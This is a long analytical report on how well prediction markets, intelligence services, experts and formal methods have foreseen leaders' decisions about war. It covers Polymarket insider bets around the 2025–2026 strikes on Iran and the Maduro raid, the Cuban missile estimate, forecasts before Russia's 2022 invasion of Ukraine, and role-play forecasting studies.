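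On January 17, 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs from February 1 unless the United States could buy Greenland. He withdrew the threat within a week. According to the data site Accrue, some people on Polymarket had paid 25 cents for a contract on whether the tariff on Germany would take effect. That price matches the one-in-four rate, although a few purchases don't show what most traders thought. By the end, a contract on tariffs against all eight countries was trading at less than half a cent (Struct, 2026).

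NDTV reported that American stocks and government bonds plunged as the dispute over Greenland escalated, then recovered after Trump announced an agreement, although Treasury & Risk wrote that investors had mostly ignored his threats that month. NDTV added that the market reaction may have helped persuade him to retreat, as it may have done in April.

If so, a forecast of Trump's behavior can change it. Investors who are confident that he will back down have no reason to sell when he makes a threat, and if prices don't fall, he has less reason to back down. The one-in-four rate comes from a period when his threats still frightened investors, so it may be too low once they no longer do.

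## Does inside information make the forecasts accurate?

Insiders such as planners, pilots and White House aides know about a military strike before the public does, and prediction markets let them profit from it. An insider who is certain a strike is coming can buy contracts at 17 cents and collect a dollar for each, a profit of almost five times his stake. His buying raises the price, so everyone who sees the price learns part of what he knows. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called suspected insider trading "a feature, not a bug," according to Axios' *$30,000 Maduro bet sparks debate over insider trading in prediction markets*.

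If this argument is right, prices should be especially useful for secret decisions, where public evidence is weakest. But this requires insiders to trade early and in large amounts, and they have several reasons not to. A leader can call off an operation, which makes an early bet risky. A large order draws attention and uses up the cheapest offers, so the insider pays more for the rest. An official who bets on classified plans may also go to prison. The safest way for an insider to profit is to bet a modest sum at the last minute, which does little to help anyone plan ahead.

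### Three secret operations

On June 17, 2025, four days before American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, Polymarket traders put the chance of American military action by the end of the month at 46%. The price had fallen below 50% on reports that Trump's team wanted to meet Iran's foreign minister, according to Cryptonewz's *Polymarket Odds on U.S. Military Action Against Iran Slide* (2025). Asterisk recounts that traders later gave strikes that week a 58% chance, while many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect and seven B-2 bombers were already on their way.

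Traders did better than those experts, but they could have done so without inside information. Israel was already bombing Iran, and Trump had said publicly that he might join in. The comparison is also rough, because nobody counted the experts and most of them gave no probabilities.

The suspicious bets were on contracts with deadlines only a day or two away. The strike came between 18:40 and 19:05 Eastern time on Saturday, June 21. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) identifies 19 large bets, worth $164,292 in total, on a strike by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday. The bettors paid 35 cents or less per contract and placed most of the bets in the last few hours. Only one such bet was on a strike by Thursday or Friday. Eight accounts placed the 19 bets and made $1.8 million. If all of that profit came from these bets, the accounts paid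 an average of about 8 cents per contract.

Prices on all three contracts jumped sharply in the hours before the strike, so someone watching that Saturday would have had a warning. Insiders could have caused the jump, but traders who noticed the operation's decoy bombers could also have guessed that an attack was near.

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. The day before, a new Polymarket account had bet about $30,000 that he would lose power. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that an American soldier bought more than 436,000 contracts on Maduro's removal by the end of January and made over $404,000, according to regulators. He therefore paid about 7 cents per contract. If regulators are right, the price implied that Maduro would very probably stay in power even while a man who had helped plan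 the raid was buying.

American and Israeli forces struck Iran on February 28, 2026. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir describe an account called "Magamyman" that placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke. Traders then put the chance of a strike by the end of that day at 17%. The account made about $553,000, and six new accounts, which paid as little as 10 cents per contract, together made about $1.2 million.

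| Forecast | Time | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on Iran by June 30, 2025 | 4 days before | 46% | 0.29 |
| Strike on Iran that week, June 2025 | Bombers on their way | 58% | 0.18 |
| Maduro out by January 31, 2026 | Average the soldier paid, mostly the day before | about 7% | 0.86 |
| Strike on Iran by February 28, 2026 | 71 minutes before the news | 17% | 0.69 |

The last two scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get, partly because these forecasts were about when the event would happen as well as whether it would. The February contract expired on the day of the attack, so a trader who was sure of a strike in March would have been right to pay very little for it. These are three famous cases, so they can't show how often such prices are wrong.

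Suspected insiders account for little of the trading. According to Quartz, over $529 million was traded on the timing of strikes on Iran and the fate of its supreme leader. The six accounts' profits were about 0.2% of that.

### The case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke

In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier, over the Maduro bets. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he began helping to plan the raid around December 8, opened a Polymarket account around December 26 and started betting the next day. Prosecutors say he staked $33,034 in about 13 bets and made $409,881. They say that after the press reported the unusual trades, he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email.

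If these dates are right, Van Dyke had access to the plans for more than two weeks before he placed any bet. Mitts and Ofir write that the account made its largest trades only hours before the operation became public. The price in mid-December therefore did not reflect what he knew.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that the indictment ties Van Dyke to "Burdensome-Mix," the best-known of the betting accounts. Earlier, in January, the gambling consultant Dustin Gouker had pointed out that the bettor might have been someone outside the government, because news of the planned raid had leaked to several media outlets.

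Van Dyke faces three charges under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The wire fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison and each of the others up to 10. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates prediction markets, has also sued him. These are the first cases in which federal prosecutors or the CFTC have alleged insider trading on a prediction market, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). They are also the first to apply the so-called Eddie Murphy rule, which bans trading in commodities markets on information misappropriated from the government, to a prediction market.

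Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His main legal argument is that the rule doesn't apply, because geopolitical bets are not "swaps," a type of financial contract that the Commodity Exchange Act covers. His lawyers made this argument in the CFTC case, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. A week before the criminal trial, they also argued that prosecutors had no evidence linking the alleged crimes to New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that he was due to stand trial in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, with the question of whether such bets are swaps still open.

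Whether such contracts are swaps will affect how much future insiders have to fear from prosecution. If they aren't, the three charges under the Commodity Exchange Act may well fail. A wire fraud charge may not succeed either, because Mitts and Ofir note that it requires the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner. Military plans may have no such value to the government, even if they are valuable to a bettor.

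### How often longshots win, by who decides

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, looked for signs of inside information in all 435,672 contracts that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a longshot bet as purchases of at least $2,500 by one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. Across all subjects, 14% of the 66,425 longshot bets won.

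The group then sorted the 22,185 political contracts by who determines the outcome. One category covers decisions by an institution or small group, including those one leader makes on an institution's behalf, such as a president ordering a strike. A separate category covers decisions a politician makes in a personal capacity, such as which words to use in a speech.

| Who decides | Longshot bets | Share that won |
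|---|---|---|
| Institution or small group | 8,658 | 27.6% |
| One politician, in a personal capacity | 422 | 14.7% |
| Electorate or general public | 11,438 | 23.5% |
| Military and defense only (part of the first row) | not reported | 51.8% |

The categories are based on the idea that the risk depends on how many people know. A president who orders a strike needs planners, pilots and lawyers, any of whom could place a bet. But almost nobody may know what words a politician will choose, and he can change them while speaking.

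Longshot bets on institutions won only four percentage points more often than those on electorates, and military contracts may explain the whole gap. If one in seven of the longshot bets in the first row was on a military question, the rest won about 23.5% of the time, the same as bets on elections. The military share is probably higher, because military bets make up $9.3 million of the $15.3 million staked on winning longshots in that row. The study therefore offers little evidence that insiders improve prices on appointments, court rulings or interest rates.

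The military figure of 51.8% is much more striking. It is well above 35%, so these bets were priced too low, whatever their exact average price was. By contrast, cheap political contracts in general lose their buyers money on average.

However, the bets are not independent. The June 2025 strike alone produced 19 winning bets, all of which would have lost if Trump had waited until Tuesday. Of the $35 million staked on winning political longshots since 2021, about $9 million was staked in the first ten weeks of 2026, when American forces captured Maduro and struck Iran. A few operations could therefore account for much of the 51.8%, and a quieter year might produce a far lower figure. The election figure has the same problem, because Trump's 2024 victory made many longshot bets win at once.

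The group also found that 18% of accounts that made longshot bets on decisions by institutions won at least nine out of ten of them, compared with 11% for bets on electorates. An account that made a single lucky bet also counts toward these figures, so they are weak evidence on their own. On military contracts, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before trading ended. Bets that something will happen by a certain date usually lose when that date is about to pass, so this pattern is harder to explain by luck.

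It still doesn't identify insiders. The group accepts that chance, wrong public expectations and skilled analysis can all produce unusual wins. Polymarket also publishes every trade under a pseudonym, and some traders run programs that find suspicious accounts and copy their trades. So ten winning accounts may be nine imitators and one trader who was either an insider or a good guesser.

### A screen of 93,000 markets

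Mitts and Ofir, law professors at Columbia and the University of Haifa, searched for suspicious bets on every subject. They examined more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each pairing of an account with a contract. The score rises if the bet was large compared with other people's bets, large compared with the trader's own record, profitable, placed shortly before the event, and all on one side. They scored pairings instead of accounts because an insider may know about only one event.

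The screen flagged 210,718 pairings, which won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million in unusual profits. Mitts and Ofir ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to estimate the win rate luck alone would produce. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations higher.

Luck is easier to rule out than skill. Profitability is one of the five signals, so winning bets were more likely to be flagged. The unusual profits also average only about $680 per pairing, and there are more than two pairings for every contract examined. It is unlikely that so many contracts had insiders, so most flagged bettors were probably well-informed outsiders.

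Mitts says much the same in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. He calls the method "just a statistical screen" and counts traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election as informed. He and Ofir acknowledge that a profitable bet may have offset a losing one elsewhere. They consider $143 million a lower bound because they left out positions below $500 and couldn't catch traders who kept their bets small to avoid detection. But it could easily be too high as an estimate of profits from secret information.

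Another study suggests that well-informed traders strongly influence prices but are mostly not insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that Gómez-Cram and colleagues analyzed 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of them, or some 54,000, caused most of the movement of prices toward the correct outcome. They identified only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on nonpublic information.

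### How early prices move

Both screens look for people who profited. A reader of prices needs to know how far the price had moved before the public found out. Nechepurenko tried to measure this for contracts that ended in "yes," with the score

(price just before the event became public − opening price) / (1 − opening price)

A contract that opens at 20 cents and reaches 60 before the news scores 0.5, meaning half of the move came early. A score near zero means the price barely moved before the news.

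With this method, Nechepurenko could score only 88 of 12,708 contracts on military, regulatory and corporate decisions, and just 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the event changed slightly. Many contracts depended on words such as "strike" or "custody," which made it unclear exactly when the event had occurred.

The typical score was negative in every group, so prices had usually fallen between the contract's opening and the news. This is partly to be expected even if traders are perfectly rational, because the chance of a strike before a deadline shrinks with each quiet day. A contract that opens at 40 cents and drifts down to 20 before a sudden strike scores −0.33. When Nechepurenko corrected for this drift, the median for recent military, geopolitical and corporate contracts rose from −0.55 to −0.34. Only one of the 32 contracts linked to publicly documented insider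 cases could be scored. Its score was 0.012, meaning that about 1% of the price move came before the news.

These results come from too few usable contracts to rule out that insiders sometimes move prices early. But they fit the three military operations, in which the suspicious bets came in the last day or hours, and the low prices that Fan and colleagues found a day before military strikes.

Insiders can therefore make a price much more accurate for an hour without improving the forecast for the month. Suppose a contract trades at 17 cents for 30 days and an insider pushes it to 60 cents in the final hour before a strike. The Brier score for that hour falls from 0.69 to 0.16, but the average over the month stays at 0.69. An airline might be able to divert a flight on an hour's notice, but the late price change wouldn't help a company decide where to build a factory or an embassy plan an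 orderly evacuation.

A stable market price is also poor evidence that nothing is planned, because people who know of a plan may be too honest to trade on it or may be waiting to trade. And until a leader decides, nobody can trade on knowledge of the decision, which may have been the case for most of the search for a Fed chair.

Interpreting a sudden jump in price is harder. Large purchases at low prices on military contracts have been right about half the time, so they deserve attention. But Axios noted that a government could buy contracts to make an enemy expect an attack in the wrong place. War on the Rocks warns that readers may take the resulting price for the judgment of many people when it came from a single rich buyer. Programs that copy suspicious accounts would make the deception cheaper, since other people's money would push the price further.

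Insiders may also change the outcome to win a bet. GZERO Media's *The case against political prediction markets* gives the hypothetical example of a commander who retreats a day early because he has bet on it. The market price would then look accurate, but only because the bet had influenced the decision.

### What new rules would do to accuracy

On March 23, 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket announced bans on insider trading, although Rose points out that their terms already prohibited it. Polymarket's new rules bar people from trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and from betting on outcomes they can influence. A month later, Polymarket said it had referred Van Dyke to the Justice Department (Roberts, 2026, *Feds charge U.S. Army soldier who made $400,000 from Polymarket bets*).

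The exchanges differ in how well they can enforce such bans. Kalshi requires government identification, and it suspended Mark Moran, a Senate candidate who had traded on his own race (Curcio (2026), in *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*). Polymarket users can open several accounts without verifying their identities. Mitts says that investigators traced Van Dyke easily because he had used a personal email address, and that most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect. The bans will probably deter careless insiders more than careful ones.

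By April 2026, lawmakers had proposed the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, which would bar federal officials and their staff from betting on government decisions when they have nonpublic information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have prevented the bets on Maduro and Iran, because other laws already cover American military personnel and some of the bettors on Iran may have been foreigners. Even if the act worked, forecasts made weeks ahead would lose little accuracy, since insiders rarely seem to trade that early. Those forecasts might even improve if more outsiders joined the market. Mitts argues that ordinary customers avoid an exchange known for insider trading, and prices then don't reflect what those customers know.

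The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also suggests limiting how precise contracts can be. In a sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, "yes" cost 10 cents on average when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of about $9,000 on a single-day contract and $1,325 on a broad one. Broad contracts would tempt insiders less, and readers would lose little information, because Fan and colleagues found that traders were hardly better than chance at predicting dates.

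The BETS OFF Act would go furthest, banning bets on war, government actions and any event that one person could know about or control in advance. It would remove the last-minute signal and the incentive to sell secrets. It would also remove forecasts that depend little on inside information, possibly including the 58% chance given to a strike on Iran that many experts had dismissed.

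## Did experts, intelligence services and superforecasters foresee leaders' decisions about war?

Suspected insiders mostly bet in the last day or hours, so a government that wants weeks of warning before a war has to rely on people who study the leader likely to start it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades measuring how well such people forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of future events. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 forecasts. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

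On average, the experts did no better than they would have by giving all three outcomes an equal chance. Events they considered impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they considered nearly certain did not happen. Tetlock also tested simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, and found no subject on which the experts clearly beat them. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields.

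These results don't show that an analyst will be wrong about next month. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) write that the experts did worst on long-term forecasts, often five years or more ahead, and when they had strong theories and did not feel accountable for their answers. Even at long range, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997.

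### The tournaments

Forecasters did better in the tournament that American intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. Tetlock's team won, and each season it put the superforecasters into groups that could share information.

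Atanasov and colleagues cite a finding that superforecaster teams were also more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. That comparison partly reflects a difference in method, because the analysts traded on an internal market while an algorithm combined the superforecasters' stated probabilities. *Who Predicted 2022* reports that the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants in a public contest on the events of that year. But a plain average of all 508 entries did just as well.

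Nobody seems to have counted how many tournament questions depended on one leader's choice. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives examples ranging from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Of the 398 questions in a later tournament, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, classify about 45% as clearly tied to a series of numbers, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi. Leaders' choices could have decided only some of the rest, which included elections and resignations. The superforecasters' lead on central bank decisions is more relevant, but those decisions come on fixed dates and after public hints.

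### Missiles in Cuba

In *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962), an estimate completed on September 19, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to protect Fidel Castro's government from the United States. They recognized that nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but wrote that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show far more willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown before. On October 14, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

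Sherman Kent headed the board that drafted the estimate. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) explains that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles and reasoned from precedent. They thought Soviet leaders would surely consider missiles in Cuba too dangerous, because those leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how angry Americans were about a communist government there.

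The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers in Cuba that could have referred to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of them should have given analysts pause, but none had arrived by September 19. The analysts gave no probability, though Kent recalled their judgment as "highly unlikely." If that meant about 7%, the figure he used for "almost certainly not," the forecast's Brier score is 0.86.

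Kent's main defense is that Khrushchev made the mistake. He wrote that the analysts missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." By October 28 the Soviets had realized they had misjudged the United States, and Kent took this as evidence that his analysts had understood the American mood better than Khrushchev had.

Kent thought that for such estimates to work, the leader has to be in his right mind, discuss the decision with advisers, know his country's traditional interests and be well informed. He wrote that analysts had been right in hundreds of such cases, but he gave no count of the misses. He thought that when a leader departs sharply from normal behavior, analysts without hard evidence will probably get him wrong every time.

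Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replied that the analysts had assumed Khrushchev thought like a Western official. They also assumed that he understood American anger over Cuba, and Kent's article gives no sign that anyone checked this. According to Smith, Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and expected the missiles to prevent one once they were operational.

The analysts had therefore identified Khrushchev's main motive correctly. Kent admits that they did not argue that the Soviets might try to strengthen the same deterrent with long-range missiles. This omission damages Kent's defense more than the failure to foresee a blunder does, because the analysts could have taken the possibility of missiles seriously without assuming that Khrushchev was irrational.

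John McCone, the CIA's director, did take them seriously. He told a White House group on August 10 that the Soviets would accept the risk. The State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* contains his objection to the estimate, which was that the Soviets might take "an unexpected risk" to get a base in Cuba because it would give them a powerful bargaining position in other disputes. He was right, but Smith cites a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his dissent.

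Kent also rejected the idea that analysts should report every terrible thing an enemy might do, because policymakers would stop listening. Stating a probability would have met part of this objection. A forecast of a 15% chance of missiles would still have scored badly, at 0.72, but President Kennedy would have learned from it that an unlikely event was worth more reconnaissance flights. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of American intelligence. That verdict reflects the size of the danger as well as the error.

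### What each side saw in Ukraine

American and British intelligence had much better evidence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes what the agencies saw in autumn 2021. Satellite images showed tens of thousands of Russian troops moving toward the border. Intercepted military messages never mentioned an invasion, but some described actions that would make little sense without one. Russia was building up its reserves, and pro-Russian groups in Ukraine were making preparations that could support an attack.

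In early November, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to warn Putin, who would speak to him only by phone. Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea. President Biden later asked Burns whether he thought Putin would invade, and Burns said yes.

French and German officials also knew about the troops but thought Putin was bluffing to put pressure on Ukraine. France's ambassador in Kyiv said the two sides "differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head." Many European analysts considered Putin largely rational and expected an invasion to fail. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. Even that would be about 4 million people, far too many for the force Russia had assembled. Polish intelligence found that the troops in Belarus, who would have to march on Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short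 of fuel and ammunition, and concluded that they were a distraction.

Trust also mattered, because the Americans often hid the origin of their most sensitive evidence. One European foreign minister, who had believed the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, reminded Secretary of State Antony Blinken of that.

The Europeans correctly judged that the plan was bad but wrongly inferred that Putin would reject it. That inference depended on Putin knowing the plan was bad. The head of Poland's foreign intelligence service assumed that Russia's spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his army. This was Kent's condition that a leader be well informed, and again it was not met. Putin had planned the war with a tiny circle, and nobody who knew Ukraine well had rigorously criticized the plan.

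Academics and think-tank researchers made much the same argument. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a study of what experts published before the war, found that those who doubted an invasion mostly based their doubts on the enormous harm it would do to Russia. According to the study, they underestimated the regime's growing willingness to take risks and how poorly it understood Ukrainian and Western views. Experts were divided, however. In a survey of scholars around that time, 60% of regional specialists expected Russia to use new military force against Ukraine within a year, although an attack much smaller than the invasion would have counted.

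American and British services wrongly expected Russian troops to take Kyiv within weeks, partly because they relied too much on Russia's own view of its army. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington research center CSIS, describes experts' judgments of the two armies as wildly wrong.

*Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) shows that commentators split along the same lines. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, and concluded that Putin would not try. The writers Anatoly Karlin and Richard Hanania predicted the invasion but expected little resistance. People who expected an easy war could more readily believe that Putin would start it, so some of them forecast the invasion correctly partly because they shared his mistaken belief that it would be easy.

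### What forecasters said, by date

The best public series of forecasts comes from Metaculus, a site where volunteers state probabilities. Most of the figures below are from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), and those for January 31 and February 2 are from *Ukraine Warcasting*.

| Date | Chance that Russia would invade in 2022 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| December 12 | 35% | 0.42 |
| January 18 | 52% | 0.23 |
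| January 31 | 44% | 0.31 |
| February 2 | 49% | 0.26 |
| February 12 | 65% | 0.12 |
| February 19 | 75% | 0.06 |
| February 22 | 89% | 0.01 |

Metaculus describes the rise as steady, but the two added figures point to a dip in late January. Its forecasters put the chance of an invasion above 50% five weeks before the attack, then lowered it to 50% or less, and had raised it above 50% again by about 12 days before the attack.

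Metaculus also publishes a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* reports that in February this forecast stood at 65% when the ordinary median was 79%. The weighting made the forecast worse in this case, though it usually helps.

Other crowds were slower. *Ukraine Warcasting* reports that Manifold, a play-money market, was at 36% on February 14 and barely reached 50% before the invasion. The real-money market Insight Prediction was at 78% on the eve of the attack, according to *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

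*Ukraine Warcasting* also judges that Metaculus appeared to do better than the superforecasters at Good Judgment, but does not determine how much of the difference came from the wording of the questions. The wording varied widely. On Good Judgment's public site, a question from Nick-Nolan (2021) counted any Russian ground forces that entered without Kyiv's consent, except in Crimea. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 troops. Its crowd finished at 89%, but the question was settled four days after the invasion began, so that figure may not be a forecast.

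The superforecaster Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours (2022) that in January he thought an invasion of Ukraine made no sense and so probably wouldn't happen. He now calls this mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see the world as you do. He changed his mind in February, when Russia was moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts, and when he began to take Putin's ideology seriously. But he still defends assuming that leaders try to act sensibly, because forecasting would be very hard if they might do something random at any time.

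Clay Graubard, a graduate student who ran a forecasting website, put the probability at 62% by about January 1. He eventually spent eight or nine hours a day on this one question, which few volunteers or superforecasters with other jobs could do. Even he lowered his estimate during January as American and Russian officials held talks.

These forecasts can't be treated as independent of the intelligence services. Biden had ordered officials to declassify much of what they knew, and RAND's question opened with an American report that Russia planned to invade with 175,000 troops. The public forecasters were therefore partly estimating whether the Americans were right.

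The services published no probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts properly. If Burns's "yes" in November meant 90%, it would score 0.01, far better than Metaculus a month later. But American officials had also feared military action in April 2021, when Russian troops first massed on the border. Biden called Putin and offered a summit, and the troops' exercises soon ended. Either the April warning was a false alarm or the offer postponed an attack, and a forecaster would get the same score either way.

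### Before Putin had decided

The CIA never established when Putin decided to invade Ukraine. Some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as the most likely time, according to the Taipei Times. He had just changed the constitution so that he could stay in power beyond 2024, and he was spending the pandemic in isolation, reading Russian history. These clues look significant because an invasion followed, but in 2020 they would have fit many other plans.

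If those analysts are right, Putin had already decided, and his decision stayed hidden throughout the crisis, as Khrushchev's had in September 1962. But even in December 2021, American and British officials had a fairly clear picture of the war plan and no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. Someone who accepted everything they knew about the plan could still reasonably have thought he might not invade.

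A forecaster can put a probability on a decision before the leader has made it. Preparations raise that probability, especially costly ones that would serve little purpose in a bluff. More people also know about the preparations than about the leader's intentions. The Intercept (2022) reports that American intelligence found Putin's intentions hard to determine, but that with every order he gave, more officials had to learn something about the operation.

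Most of Putin's circle knew less than the CIA. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov and spokesman Dmitry Peskov did not know about the invasion plan, according to two Russian sources. Dmitry Kozak, Putin's chief negotiator on Ukraine, did not fully realize until February 21 that an invasion was coming. A spy in the foreign ministry might therefore have sincerely reported that no war was planned. Kozak may even have reassured Ukraine's leaders through his regular talks with President Zelenskiy's chief of staff, who did not expect a major invasion either.

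By late evening on February 23, 2022, American, British and Polish services had determined that Russia had issued the orders to attack Ukraine. Around then Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, landed in Kyiv for meetings the next day, and Polish intelligence had to help him leave by road. The Americans had been able to warn him months earlier because a large army takes so long to prepare an invasion. Intelligence services get much less warning of a strike by a few bombers, like the one on Iran in 2025.

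### The scored record of intelligence analysts

For ordinary forecasts, with lower stakes than those about Cuba or Ukraine, the best evidence is a Canadian study. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. They found that the forecasts were very well calibrated and that analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones. The forecasts came from two teams that covered the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*).

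The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. The probabilities they gave were somewhat too low for likely events and somewhat too high for unlikely ones, particularly on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Le found a similar fault in the prices on political prediction markets. An analyst who hedges therefore isn't necessarily ignorant, and a policymaker with access to the analysts' past scores could correct for the hedging.

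Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the Canadian record contradicts Tetlock's findings about experts. The analysts worked under their superiors' scrutiny, and 96% of their forecasts were for less than a year ahead. The best tournament teams had similar Brier scores over similar periods. But more than half of the Canadian forecasts had perfect or nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions had fairly obvious answers.

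Forecasts about war show how this can mislead. Policy Options gives an example from the Canadian reports, in which an analyst put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at one in ten. If neither did, the forecast scored 0.01. Now suppose that wars begin in 2% of such cases. An analyst who says 10% every time will average

0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.026

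which looks excellent, although she never gave any of the wars a higher probability than the rest. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point with an analyst who is wrong only once and misses World War III.

Breaking down forecast accuracy by who makes the decision would help show how well analysts foresee leaders' choices. The description of the Canadian data, also titled *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists the analyst's experience and each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, but not whether the outcome depended on one leader.

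American evidence is harder to interpret because intelligence reports often give no numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018) had analysts read reports and estimate the probabilities implied by the wording, and found that an internal prediction market was more accurate than those estimates. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel replied that the same analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market, and marginally more accurate after they had read the reports. The reports may have contained useful information that their wording failed to convey, as with the word "serious" in the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia.

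Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Few governments could therefore use their own records to check whether their intelligence services foresaw leaders' decisions about war.

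## Can a formal method predict a leader's choice?

Analysts misjudged Khrushchev in 1962 and Putin in 2022 partly because they asked what a sensible leader would do. Researchers have tried to replace that question with fixed procedures that others can repeat and score. Some ask volunteers to act out a dispute or experts to compare it with past cases. Others calculate an outcome from the positions of everyone involved, measure a leader's personality from his speeches, or ask a language model for a forecast.

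### Acting out the conflict

In a role-play forecast, volunteers play the people in a dispute and negotiate, and the decision they reach becomes the forecast. Green (2002) describes the procedure in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Each student read one role and then an account of the dispute. The students then formed groups with one person per role and met in character. In a dispute over nurses' pay, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, whom the others had to accept if they couldn't agree within half an hour. Afterward, each group was given a list of options and picked the one closest to its own decision. Eighteen of the 22 groups picked the actual settlement.

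Green gave the same material to students, who simply judged what would happen, and to game theorists, who study mathematically how rational opponents respond to each other. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. Chance is the share of answers someone would get right by picking from the list at random.

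| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steelmaker's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
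| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| Number of forecasts | – | 354 | 101 | 105 |

Most people would not have expected this result. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing students. Game theorists with five or more years of experience did no better than those with less.

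The role-play groups beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. Combining the groups' decisions helped further. Their most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. Eight conflicts are still a small sample, however many students take part in each one.

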